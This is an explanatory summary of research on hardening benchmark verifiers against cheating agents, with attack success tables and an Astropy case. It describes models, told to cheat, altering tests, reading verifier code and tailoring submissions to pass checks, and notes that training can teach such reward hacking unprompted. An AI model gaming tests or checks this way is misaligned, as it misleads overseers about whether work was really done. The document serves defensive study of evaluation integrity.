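If the verifier runs in the agent's workspace, the agent may be able to change the tests or the programs the tests depend on. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first looked for such weaknesses in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks by asking three leading models to cheat without showing them the verifiers' code. The models succeeded in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they succeeded in 47 of 89.

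The researchers first ran the verifier in a separate sandbox and copied only the agent's expected outputs into it. They then repaired the remaining weaknesses in a loop. A model with access to the verifier's code searched for an exploit, and another instance proposed a repair. The system accepted the repair only if it passed a review, known good solutions still passed the verifier, and a fresh attempt could still solve the task. The next attack targeted the repaired verifier.

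GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker OpenAI model, made these repairs on 102 terminal tasks. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5, a stronger Anthropic model, succeeded in each attempt.

| Type of attempt | Original | Separated | Separated and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with published exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with access to the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
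| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Using a separate verifier more than halved the success of attacks without hints and did not harm honest work. It barely helped once the attacker could read the verifier's code, and for GPT-5.6-Sol the success of such attacks rose slightly, from 82.4% to 89.9%. A separate verifier still has to judge whatever the agent submits, so an agent that can read the checks can tailor its submission to pass them. Repeated repair helped against all three kinds of attack, but the strongest attacks on Opus 5's version of the test still succeeded more than half the time.

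These rates come from agents told to cheat, so they overstate how often an ordinary agent would. GPT-5.6-Sol also classified which successes counted as cheating, including its own. But during training, a policy can learn to cheat without being told to if its samples include an exploit that earns the full reward.

Repairing one batch of exploits is less effective than searching again after each repair. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks and made a single repair with the same safeguards for honest solutions, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of attacks with access to the code. Without those safeguards, its attack success rate was 72.5%, but the success rate for honest solutions fell to 83.0%. A stricter verifier can evidently block good work as well as cheating, so teams should test for both after each change.

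One task, fixing a bug in the Python astronomy library Astropy, shows why separation needs this follow-up. After separation, the system still copied the whole application folder into the verifier's sandbox, so any tests the agent had altered could replace the real ones. The first repair was to copy only the file the agent was supposed to fix.
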